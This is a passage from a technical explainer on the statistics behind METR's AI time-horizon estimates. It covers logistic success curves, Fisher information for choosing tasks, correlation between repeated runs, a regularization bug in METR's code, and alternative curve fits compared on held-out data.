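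The bootstrap resamples task families first because a model's results on tasks in the same family tend to be correlated. Resampling only individual tasks would treat 20 versions of a puzzle as 20 independent pieces of evidence, which would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Even so, the ranges are wide. On TH1.1, METR estimates 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a range of 117 to 480, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 170 to 729. These ranges show how much the estimates might vary with a different set of tasks. Rerunning a model on the same tasks usually changes its estimate less. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it reran some models on the original tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270 minutes, a small change compared with its range of 104 to 1,285 on the old software. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more, from 122 to 164 minutes,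 but also stayed well within its range.

The errors are also shared between models. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon goes up. METR may therefore still be able to tell two models apart when their ranges overlap, because both were tested on the same tasks. The shared errors are also why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend over time more than any single horizon.

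### Horizons at other success rates

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Turning the formula around to solve for t gives

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is therefore 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. METR's March 2026 fit for Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The full curve for the example looks like this:

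| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The chance falls slowly. Doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours costs only ten percentage points.

A small change in the slope changes the 80% horizon a lot. With the same 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 2.1 hours, and a slope of 1 gives 3 hours. The formula becomes hard to believe at very high success rates. The example model's 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, a figure that depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve at its far end. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because, it says, they would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

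### Two units for the slope

Slopes come in two units, and sources don't always say which they use. The b in the formulas above is per natural-log unit, meaning the change in log-odds when a task becomes 2.72 times as long. METR's code uses base-2 logarithms, so its raw slopes are the change in log-odds per doubling. To convert:

slope per doubling = b × 0.693

b = slope per doubling / 0.693

The example's slope of 0.6 is per unit of natural log, or 0.42 per doubling, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.5. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, but that figure is per doubling and corresponds to a b of 0.87. Confusing the two units would change the example's 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to 2.4.

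METR also uses this average to estimate horizons from other benchmarks. A single total score can't determine both h and b, so METR assumes a slope of 0.6 per doubling and finds the h that reproduces the total. On METR's own suite, these estimates were usually within 25% of the full fit's and always within a factor of two. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models on it have slopes below 0.25 per doubling, because human time then predicts AI success too weakly for a horizon to be very meaningful.

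### Why the curve might be logistic

METR took the logistic curve from item response theory, but researchers have also tried to explain why success should fall with task length in roughly this way.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He treats a task as a long chain of small steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the risk per minute of human time is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

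p = 2^(−t/h)

A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and 12.5% for a three-hour task. This curve has no separate slope to estimate. It looks similar to a logistic curve in log time but isn't exactly one.

Jacob Hilton's alternative, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part. (The Bradley–Terry model rates players in contests such as chess, and gives each player odds of winning in proportion to their strength.) In Hilton's version, the AI model and the task each draw a set of random numbers, and the model succeeds if it has the highest number. Stronger models and longer tasks draw more numbers. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a model with 30 draws beats a task with 10 draws 30 times out of 40. If the number of draws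 for a task is proportional to its length, this gives

p = h / (h + t)

which is exactly METR's logistic curve with b = 1. The two accounts make different predictions:

| | Constant failure rate | Hilton's contest |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the 50% point, per natural-log unit | 1.39 | 1 |
| Slope per doubling | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 32% | 25% |
| Chance on a task four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |

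Hilton ran METR's original code to get the slopes. For 14 AI models, b ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86, which is a bit below his prediction but closer to it than to Ord's. He suggests that errors in the human times flatten the curve, and METR's regularization mistake would also have flattened it slightly. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate predicts a factor of about three, so this finding also suggests a flatter curve than a constant rate would give.

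This does not rule out constant failure rates, however, because the rate may differ between tasks. If a model has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, 4.5 times shorter. The combined curve is shallower than one with a single half-life because the model already fails at short lengths on the first group and still succeeds at long lengths on the second. Zhao proves that every logistic curve in log time with b of 1 or less could come from a mixture of constant failure rates.

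In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that AI agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. Zhao's proof undercuts that conclusion too, because the same curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Zhao also tested an assumption behind the chain-of-steps picture, that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 arithmetic chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the difference. Adding steps to a task can therefore make its earlier steps harder, though these were artificial problems and the size of the effect may not carry over to software.

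Hilton's account doesn't allow for a model failing on something easier than the hardest part of a task. Ord replied that it would be more natural to treat a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the model has to pass. Hilton agrees that ideally longer tasks would be modeled as having both more parts and harder ones, but he thinks the data are too noisy to fit the extra parameters. He recommends keeping the two-parameter logistic curve for now, which seems sensible. Both accounts give some reason to expect the success rate to decline smoothly with log time, but neither is accurate enough for METR to skip estimating the slope.

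### What 50% means on real tasks

Recall that the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon split roughly into thirds: always solved, never solved and mixed. (The horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in that example comes from the older suite; on TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes.)

If every run on these tasks had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but they agreed on around two thirds. Zhao notes that across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs are unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

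This changes what a user should expect from trying again. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third. If it passes a task from the full set once, it has an 83% chance of passing that task again. If it fails once, there is a two-thirds chance that it never solves that task, so more attempts would probably be wasted.

Models are also more dependable than the curve alone suggests, because their results are consistent across runs of the same task. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's reanalysis of METR's runs, which estimated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On TH1.1, that length was 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length had the same chance of success, it would be nearly seven times shorter at METR's average slope.

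The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI model can work. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In its comparison of domains, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its visual interface.

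Even within software, the time horizon depends on whose times METR uses. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues compared them with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on real issues from that repository. The newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long, and one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a newcomer 81. AI models performed about as well on these issues as the newcomers' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only a few minutes of work for someone who knows the code well.

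## Why tasks near 50% success tell the most

METR makes about 1,000 runs to place one AI model on its scale, yet the range for the model's time horizon can still span a factor of four. One reason is that many of these runs have predictable results. For example, picking out the file that contains a password takes a person a few seconds. A model with a horizon of several hours will almost certainly succeed, so we learn almost nothing about its ability when it does. Truong and Koyejo compare this to asking a genius to add 1 and 1. We learn just as little when a model fails a task far beyond its ability. We learn the most from tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing.

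### The information in one run

Fisher information, which takes its name from the statistician Ronald Fisher, puts a number on this. Take a single run, and let y be 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of the result is

y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

In the 2PL, p grows at a rate of a × p × (1 − p) as ability increases. Most of the terms then cancel in the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ability, which is

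a × (y − p)

This is how strongly the run pulls the ability estimate up or down. Suppose the slope is 1 and the model has a 95% chance of success. A success pulls the estimate up with a strength of 0.05, and a failure pulls it down with a strength of 0.95. Since successes are 19 times as common, the two pulls cancel out on average. Fisher information is the average of the squared pull, here 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475. The general formula is

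information = a² × p × (1 − p)

As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out, p × (1 − p) is simply the variance of the result, so information is the uncertainty about the result multiplied by the squared slope. It is highest at p = 0.5:

| Chance of success | p × (1 − p) | Share of the maximum | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
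| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0475 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 4% | 25 |

Information falls slowly at first as the success rate moves away from 50%, so a task doesn't have to be at exactly 50% to be useful. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) suggests success rates between 15% and 85% as a general guide for informative experiments. A task at either end of that range still provides half the maximum information.

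A rare failure on an easy task moves the ability estimate a lot, but it doesn't make the estimate any more precise than a pass would. Precision depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, and for a logistic curve, each task adds a² × p × (1 − p) to that curvature whether the model passes or fails.

### From information to precision

The information from different tasks adds up if the tasks are independent, meaning that once we know the model's ability and the tasks' difficulties, the model's result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. The standard error of the ability estimate is then 1 divided by the square root of the total information (Partchev, 2004, *A visual guide to item response theory*).

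If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks with a slope of 1, the tasks provide 20 × 0.25 = 5 units of information, so the standard error of its ability estimate is 1/√5, or about 0.45 log-odds units. If its chance is 95% on each task, the 20 tasks provide only 0.95 units, and the standard error is 1.03. An evaluator would need 5/0.0475, or about 105, of these easier tasks to match the precision of the 20 tasks at 50%.

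We can turn this into hours with METR's average slope of 0.87 per unit of natural log. Twenty independent tasks at 50% give a standard error of 0.45/0.87, or 0.51, in the log of the horizon. The 95% range extends by a factor of about 2.7 in each direction, so a model with a true horizon of 2 hours could get an estimate of 45 minutes or 5.5 hours. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

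The example with three models and four tasks was far too small by this measure. Even if we treat the task difficulties as known, model A's ability of 1.29 has a standard error of about 1.2, nearly as large as its lead over model B.

None of these calculations use the model's actual results. They require only the task difficulties, their slopes and a guess at the model's ability, so an evaluator can work out how precise a test will be before running it. The difficulty is that a test usually has to cover many models. Compare a test whose 20 tasks all have a difficulty of 0 with one whose 20 tasks are evenly spaced from −4 to 4, all with slope 1:

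| | Standard error at ability 0 | Standard error at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks at difficulty 0 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Tasks spread from −4 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The concentrated test is better for a model with ability 0 but worse for one with ability 3. An evaluator who can choose tasks separately for each model avoids this trade-off. Truong and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, and choosing questions by Fisher information gave a more accurate ability estimate over the first 200 questions than choosing them at random.

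### Steep tasks are informative over a narrower range

Information is proportional to the square of the slope, so a task with slope 2 provides four times as much information at its 50% point as a task with slope 1. Even at 80% success, the slope-2 task provides more information (0.64) than the slope-1 task does at 50% (0.25). The rule that tasks near 50% success are the most informative therefore applies only when comparing tasks with the same slope.

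The advantage of steep tasks disappears quickly as ability and difficulty move apart:

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information at slope 0.5 | Information at slope 1 | Information at slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At a distance of 3, the steep task is the least informative of the three, because the model's result on it is almost certain in advance. *Optimal item discrimination and maximum information* (1999) derives the most informative slope for each distance. If the model can't pass by guessing, that slope is about 2.4 divided by the distance.

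Real benchmarks often have few informative questions for any given model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculated how much information each question provides about a model of median ability. On three of its safety benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, the vast majority of questions provided very little, and a few steep ones dominated the total. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of questions provided almost no information (less than 0.0001), and that this was worst for the weakest and strongest models.

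Such calculations treat the estimated slopes and difficulties as exact. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* also averaged the information over the uncertainty in those estimates, which changed the ranking of the questions considerably. For a model at the 75th percentile of ability, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.40, so questions that looked informative by one method tended to look uninformative by the other. An evaluator with few AI models should therefore not rely too much on a list of the most informative questions.

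### The same rule for task difficulty

A pass raises the estimate of the model's ability and lowers the estimate of the task's difficulty with equal strength. The derivative with respect to difficulty is −a × (y − p), and squaring it removes the minus sign, so one run also provides a² × p × (1 − p) of information about the task's difficulty. Runs by AI models that solve the task about half the time provide the most information about its difficulty.

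There are far fewer AI models than tasks, which limits how precisely each task's difficulty can be estimated. Nguyen and Fithian had results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If all 26 models had a 50% chance of success on a task of slope 1, the standard error of its difficulty would be 0.39. But models whose time horizons range from minutes to many hours can't all have a 50% chance on the same task. If only five do, and the other 21 are nearly certain to succeed or fail, the standard error is about 0.89.

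A joint fit therefore can't estimate the difficulty of a very hard task precisely until some models start to solve it. METR's method avoids this problem by basing difficulty on how long the task takes humans. In a joint fit, uncertainty about the difficulties also makes the ability estimates more uncertain, so the standard errors above, which treat difficulties as known, are somewhat too small.

### Guessing and accidental failures

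On a multiple-choice question, a model can succeed by luck, so a success is weaker evidence of ability. If c is the success rate from guessing alone, the information becomes

a² × (1 − p)/p × ((p − c)/(1 − c))²

The most informative success rate is now above 50%:

| Success rate from guessing | Most informative success rate | Maximum information at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25 |
| One in four | 68% | 0.155 |
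| One in two | 81% | 0.090 |

A yes-or-no question is thus never more informative than a question without guessing that the model passes 90% of the time.

Guessing reduces the information from hard questions the most. Without guessing, a question two units above the model's ability provides as much information as one two units below it, 0.105. With a one-in-four chance of guessing right, the information falls to 0.076 for the easier question and 0.028 for the harder one. The harder question loses more because a success on it is quite likely to be luck. This is one reason to prefer tasks that a model has to carry out when testing near the limit of its ability.

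Agentic tasks have the opposite problem, because a model may do everything right and still fail when a server crashes or the grader rejects a valid answer. The success curve then levels off below 100%. *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model* (Magis, 2013) analyzes curves with such a ceiling. If 5% of otherwise successful runs fail by accident, the most informative success rate drops only from 50% to about 45%, and the maximum information falls only from 0.25 to 0.23. But on a task three units below the model's ability, the information falls by more than half, from 0.045 to 0.021, because it is hard to tell whether the model or the task caused a failure.

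### Finding the slope

So far we have assumed that the slope is known. METR has to estimate it for each AI model, and tasks with a success rate of exactly 50% don't help with this. If a model passes half of a set of two-hour tasks, its horizon is about two hours, but a steep curve and a shallow curve can both pass through that point. Telling them apart requires the model's results on shorter or longer tasks.

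The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the slope is the difference between ability and difficulty multiplied by (y − p). At 50% success, this difference is zero, so neither a pass nor a failure affects the slope estimate. The information about the slope is the squared difference multiplied by p × (1 − p). This information is highest at success rates of about 8% and 92%.

Estimating both ability and slope therefore requires a compromise. Statisticians worked out this compromise for experiments like one from 1935, described by Atkinson and Woods, that exposed groups of about 60 beetles to eight doses of insecticide. The dose that kills half the beetles plays the same role as the 50% time horizon. A common design criterion, D-optimality, minimizes the area of the joint uncertainty region for the two parameters. For a logistic curve, it puts half of the observations where the success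 rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) shows that other common criteria also lead to two points placed symmetrically around the middle.

For a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, the best two task lengths for estimating both ability and slope are about 20 minutes and 12 hours. Tasks of these lengths provide 58% of the information about ability that tasks at 50% success would provide, and 79% of the maximum information about the slope.

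The 80% horizon makes the conflict clearer. It is about 24 minutes for the same model, and calculating it from the 50% horizon requires the slope. The table shows roughly how far the 95% range extends in each direction with 20 independent tasks:

| Model's chance of success on the tasks | Range for the 50% horizon | Range for the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on all 20 | Factor of 2.7 | Not estimable without a known slope |
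| 18% on ten, 82% on ten | Factor of 3.8 | Factor of 5.9 |
| 80% on all 20 | Not estimable without a known slope | Factor of 3.5 |

(The ranges for tasks of a single length are somewhat optimistic, because converting a success rate into minutes also requires a slope, which can't be estimated from those tasks.) The best tasks for estimating a model's 50% horizon are thus poor for estimating its 80% horizon, and vice versa, so a suite with many tasks around the 50% point may still give a weak estimate of the 80% horizon.

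A drawback of the two-point design is that an evaluator has to know the ability and slope roughly in advance to place the tasks, and wrong guesses can make the design much less efficient. Atkinson and Woods measure this as efficiency, where 50% means that the design needs twice as many observations as the best one. If the true slope is twice what the evaluator assumed, the tasks are too far from the middle and the efficiency is 58%. If it is half, they are too close together and the efficiency is 75%. The efficiency falls to 6% if the true slope is four times the assumed one, and to 42% if it is a quarter. It is therefore safer to place the tasks too close to 50% success than too far from it.

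Two task lengths also can't show whether the logistic curve is correct, since some logistic curve will fit any two success rates that fall with length. Checking the shape takes at least three lengths, preferably many more.

The same calculation applies to choosing AI models to estimate a task's difficulty and slope. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) adapts the two points to questions that test-takers can answer correctly by guessing. When that chance is one in four, its rule selects test-takers with success rates of about 38% and 87%.

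### Runs are not tasks

Runs of the same task tend to agree, so we learn less from each repeat. Once a model has passed a task five times, we would usually expect it to pass again. The sixth result is then nearly certain in advance, and we learn little from it, as with an easy task. If 20 tasks at 50% give a standard error of 0.45, running each one six times and counting 120 independent results would give 0.18, which is too low.

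That is why Nguyen and Fithian found 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs to be unanimous, against about 60% expected from independent runs. (The expected share is already high because many tasks are far from 50%. At a 95% success rate, six independent runs all agree about 74% of the time.)

A standard formula converts the number of runs n on a task into an effective number of independent runs:

effective runs = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

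Here r is the correlation between runs of the same task. If r is 0, every run counts fully. If r is 1, all runs of a task give the same result and count as one.

The tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, a third of them always solved, a third never and a third mixed, provide an example. If GPT-5's chance on the mixed tasks is 50%, r is two thirds, and six runs are worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.667), or about 1.4 independent runs. This changes the calculation for the 20 tasks considerably:

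| Tasks and runs | Total runs | Standard error at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one run each | 20 | 0.45 |
| 20 tasks, six runs each | 120 | 0.38 |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 0.37 |
| 40 tasks, one run each | 40 | 0.32 |

Twenty new tasks are better than any number of reruns of the old ones.

The 50% in the rule is the chance of success that the fit predicts before anyone has seen the result, so a task that GPT-5 always solves can still be among the most informative in the suite. For the first run, it doesn't matter whether the uncertainty comes from the model behaving unpredictably or from our not knowing which two-hour tasks suit it. It matters a great deal for the second run, which adds little if the model always gets the same result on that task.

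Nguyen and Fithian's own fit includes a parameter for the correlation among runs that remains after accounting for the model's ability and the task's difficulty, since ability and difficulty can't fully describe how a particular model handles a particular task. The parameter reduces the weight of tasks with many runs because those runs are partly redundant. METR's fit gives tasks no extra weight for additional runs.

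*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between repeated runs on the same short programming problem. Sixteen AI models attempted 99 recent LeetCode problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. On average, the five runs all passed or all failed on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation was 0.744, so five runs gave about as much information as 1.26 independent runs. Treating all the runs as independent made the uncertainty ranges for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should be. With correct ranges, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the range by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most.

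These figures don't apply directly to an item response fit. The correlation of 0.744 comes partly from the mix of easy and hard problems, which a fit that includes each problem's difficulty would already account for. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also points out that the correlation depends on both the spread of difficulty in the test and the agent's consistency. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied, and leave open whether reruns would help as little at higher temperatures.

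Related tasks raise the same problem. Under METR's weights, a family of four tasks counts as two, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.33 between tasks. A family of 20 counts as about 4.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. If the correlation in the larger family were also 0.33, its 20 tasks would count as fewer than three.

Reruns still make sense when new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that on their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. A long software task probably costs far more than that, because someone has to design it, test it and time skilled people doing it. Reruns are also the only way to estimate r. If METR had run each task once, GPT-5 would still have passed about half of the tasks near its horizon, but nobody could have known that it solves many of them every time.

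## How easy tasks far from 50% still move the estimate

A few failures on very easy tasks can raise a strong model's 50% horizon by hours. The calculations above imply that a task a model passes 99.9% of the time provides almost no information about its ability. But they assume that the logistic curve is right, and AI models fail very easy tasks more often than the curve predicts.

### Information and influence

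Fisher information averages over the possible results of a run, weighted by their predicted probabilities, whereas influence is the effect of the result that occurs. On a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9%, a pass lowers the log-likelihood by 0.001 and a failure lowers it by 6.9. At 50%, either result lowers it by 0.7.

If the model fails such tasks only once in 1,000 runs, the failures are too rare to matter. But if it fails one run in ten, a curve that predicts 99.9% success has a total log loss of 6.9 over ten runs, compared with 3.3 for a curve that predicts 90%. The ten results are nearly 40 times as probable under the second curve, so the fit will move toward it even if that makes predictions worse elsewhere.

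What happens next depends on which numbers the fit can adjust. If it can adjust only ability, a failure on a very easy task does no more damage than any other failure. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, give an example with ten questions of known difficulty, from −4 to 4. The table shows the estimated ability of three imaginary students under the standard fit and under two robust methods, which give less weight to questions far from the student's ability:

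| Student's answers | Standard fit | Huber weights | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five easiest right | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The same, but misses the hardest of the five | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| The same, but misses the easiest of the five | −0.76 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

In the standard fit, a miss on any question lowers the estimate by the same amount. The biweight method gives no weight to a miss on the easiest question, treating it as carelessness.

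METR's fit also estimates a slope for each AI model, and a failure pulls harder on that slope the further the model's ability is from the task's difficulty. At METR's average slope, a failure pulls toward a flatter curve with a strength of 1.3 when the predicted chance of success is 80%, and 7.9 when it is 99.9%.

### A failure that lengthens the horizon

An invented suite shows the result. It has 20 tasks of one minute, 20 of one hour and 20 of eight hours, with one run each. The model passes 18 of the one-hour tasks and 12 of the eight-hour tasks. The only question is whether it passes all 20 of the one-minute tasks or fails one:

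| | Passes all 20 | Fails one, slope free to change | Fails one, slope held at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Fitted chance at 1 minute | 99.8% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Fitted chance at 1 hour | 91% | 83% | 89% |
| Fitted chance at 8 hours | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% horizon | 12.2 hours | 27.6 hours | 10.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2.7 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours |

When the slope is fitted, one failure on a one-minute task more than doubles the 50% horizon. This is the wrong direction, since a model that fails an extra task should look weaker. When the slope is held fixed, the same failure lowers the horizon.

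When the curve flattens, it pivots around a point among the tasks that constrain it most, here at about five hours and 70% success. The flatter curve is lower for tasks shorter than five hours and higher for longer ones, so the 80% horizon, which is under five hours, falls, while the 50% horizon, which is over five hours, rises. For a weak model, which fails most of the suite, the pivot is below 50% success, so flattening reduces both horizons.

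The example exaggerates the effect because its longest tasks take eight hours. Failures on 30-hour tasks would lower the right side of the curve.

### The test on Claude Opus 4.6

In a March 2026 METR research note, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, checked how much this matters in practice. He counted every Claude Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Opus 4.6 then had the longest 50% horizon of any model. The change only improved the model's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

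These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9. The two curves look roughly like this:

| Human time | Real results | Short tasks counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

Barry changed nothing about the tasks longer than 15 minutes, but the predicted chance on a 24-hour task fell by about ten percentage points.

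Nine hours isn't necessarily the better estimate, because some of the failures he removed were presumably real mistakes by the model. Those mistakes matter to a user who wants to hand over hundreds of small jobs, but they are poor evidence about 12-hour tasks. The two-parameter curve can account for them only by changing its predictions for long tasks too.

The recoding substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. METR thinks this is because that model was closest to the hard end of the suite, where few harder tasks constrain the fitted curve.

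### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's code had a similar effect on every model. The code was supposed to maximize the weighted log-likelihood. Instead it maximized

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − slope²

with C set to 10. The second term is a penalty for steep curves. Such penalties are common in machine learning, where they keep a fit from chasing noise, and this one works like a bell-curve prior on the slope with its center at zero. A slope of zero would mean that human time has no relation to success at all, which is a strange place to center a prior on METR's data.

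The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. As in the invented example, this raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models, and generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes at 50%, and rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Earlier models changed less at 50% but more at 80%.

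The penalty is technically still in the code, but METR raised C to 100,000, which makes it 10,000 times weaker relative to the data.

### Curves that tolerate easy failures

Correcting the code didn't fix the main problem, which is that a logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. Barry therefore tried 11 alternatives to METR's fit. He didn't spend long on each, because he wanted to see how far reasonable choices could move the results.

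Some change the shape of the curve. One multiplies the logistic chance by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has at least a 1-in-200 chance of failure. Barry took the figure loosely from research on human error. The Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic. The Weibull curve comes from the statistics of lifetimes and generalizes Ord's half-life, with a failure rate that can rise or fall as a task goes on. The next table compares them at a task length where the logistic curve predicts 99.9% success, with all curves equally steep at the 50% point:

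| Curve | Predicted chance of failure | Cost of a failure in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| Weibull | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| Cauchy | 5.8% | 2.8 |

The ceiling reduces the penalty for the failure only modestly, but it cuts the failure's effect on the slope to about a sixth. Most of the predicted chance of failure comes from the ceiling, so flattening the curve no longer raises that chance much. Exam data suggest that a ceiling often changes little when the questions' parameters are already known. Jian and colleagues recount that Barton and Lord rescored thousands of students in 1981 with ceilings of 99% and 98%, and judged the changes too small to matter in practice.

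Another of Barry's fits uses both the ceiling and a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task, so several failures on one odd task count for less than the same number spread over several tasks.

Two more fits, one logistic and one Cauchy, minimize squared errors instead of maximizing the likelihood. Suppose a model fails a task and the fit lowers its predicted chance of success from 99.9% to 99%. The negative log-likelihood drops from 6.9 to 4.6, but the squared error drops only from 0.998 to 0.980, so flattening the curve improves a squared-error fit very little.

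The last four don't assume a formula for the curve:

- Local regression (LOESS) fits a line around each task length using the nearest half of the data, with the closest tasks counting most.
- A monotone spline joins smooth pieces into a curve that never rises with task length.
- An isotonic fit also never rises, but doesn't have to be smooth.
- A rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

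The remaining alternative keeps the logistic curve but makes all AI models share one slope.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods spread over a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. METR's figures imply approximately these estimates for some of them:

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
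| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.3 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

(Apart from the first row, these come from undoing the corrections for noisy human times in METR's published results.)

Most of the alternatives gave recent models shorter 50% horizons than METR's fit did, by up to 35%, and many gave longer 80% horizons. The estimates generally stayed inside METR's published ranges, which are very wide, and those for models other than Opus 4.6 mostly changed less. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out just the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%.

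### Which curve predicts best

A more flexible curve will nearly always be closer to the data it was fitted to, so Barry compared the methods on data left out of the fit. For each AI model and each task family, he refitted the curve without that model's runs on that family, predicted the missing results, and scored the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood. He left out whole families because including a model's success on a 3-by-3 crossword would make its result on the 5-by-5 one unfairly easy to predict.

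The logistic fit with a shared slope scored best on both measures. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits, including the one with the regularization mistake, scored lower and close to one another.

The regularization mistake led Barry to the shared slope. Pulling slopes toward zero made little sense, so he tried pulling them toward their average instead. Predictions kept improving as he strengthened the pull, which in the limit makes all the slopes equal.

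Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison independently on 26 AI models. They split the 79 families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions on 12 measures. The shared slope predicted better than METR's fit on 11 of them. Some of the measures test the horizon itself instead of the whole curve. For the 50% horizon, every failure on a shorter task and every success on a longer one counts against the estimate. METR's fit did better on only one measure, which was of this type and weighted all tasks equally. The shared slope did better on the same test under the other two weightings, which give large families less influence.

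Nguyen and Fithian also suggest why Barry's monotone spline did not perform best. He fitted a separate spline to each AI model, whereas their more successful splines share one shape across all models.

### Why sharing a slope helps

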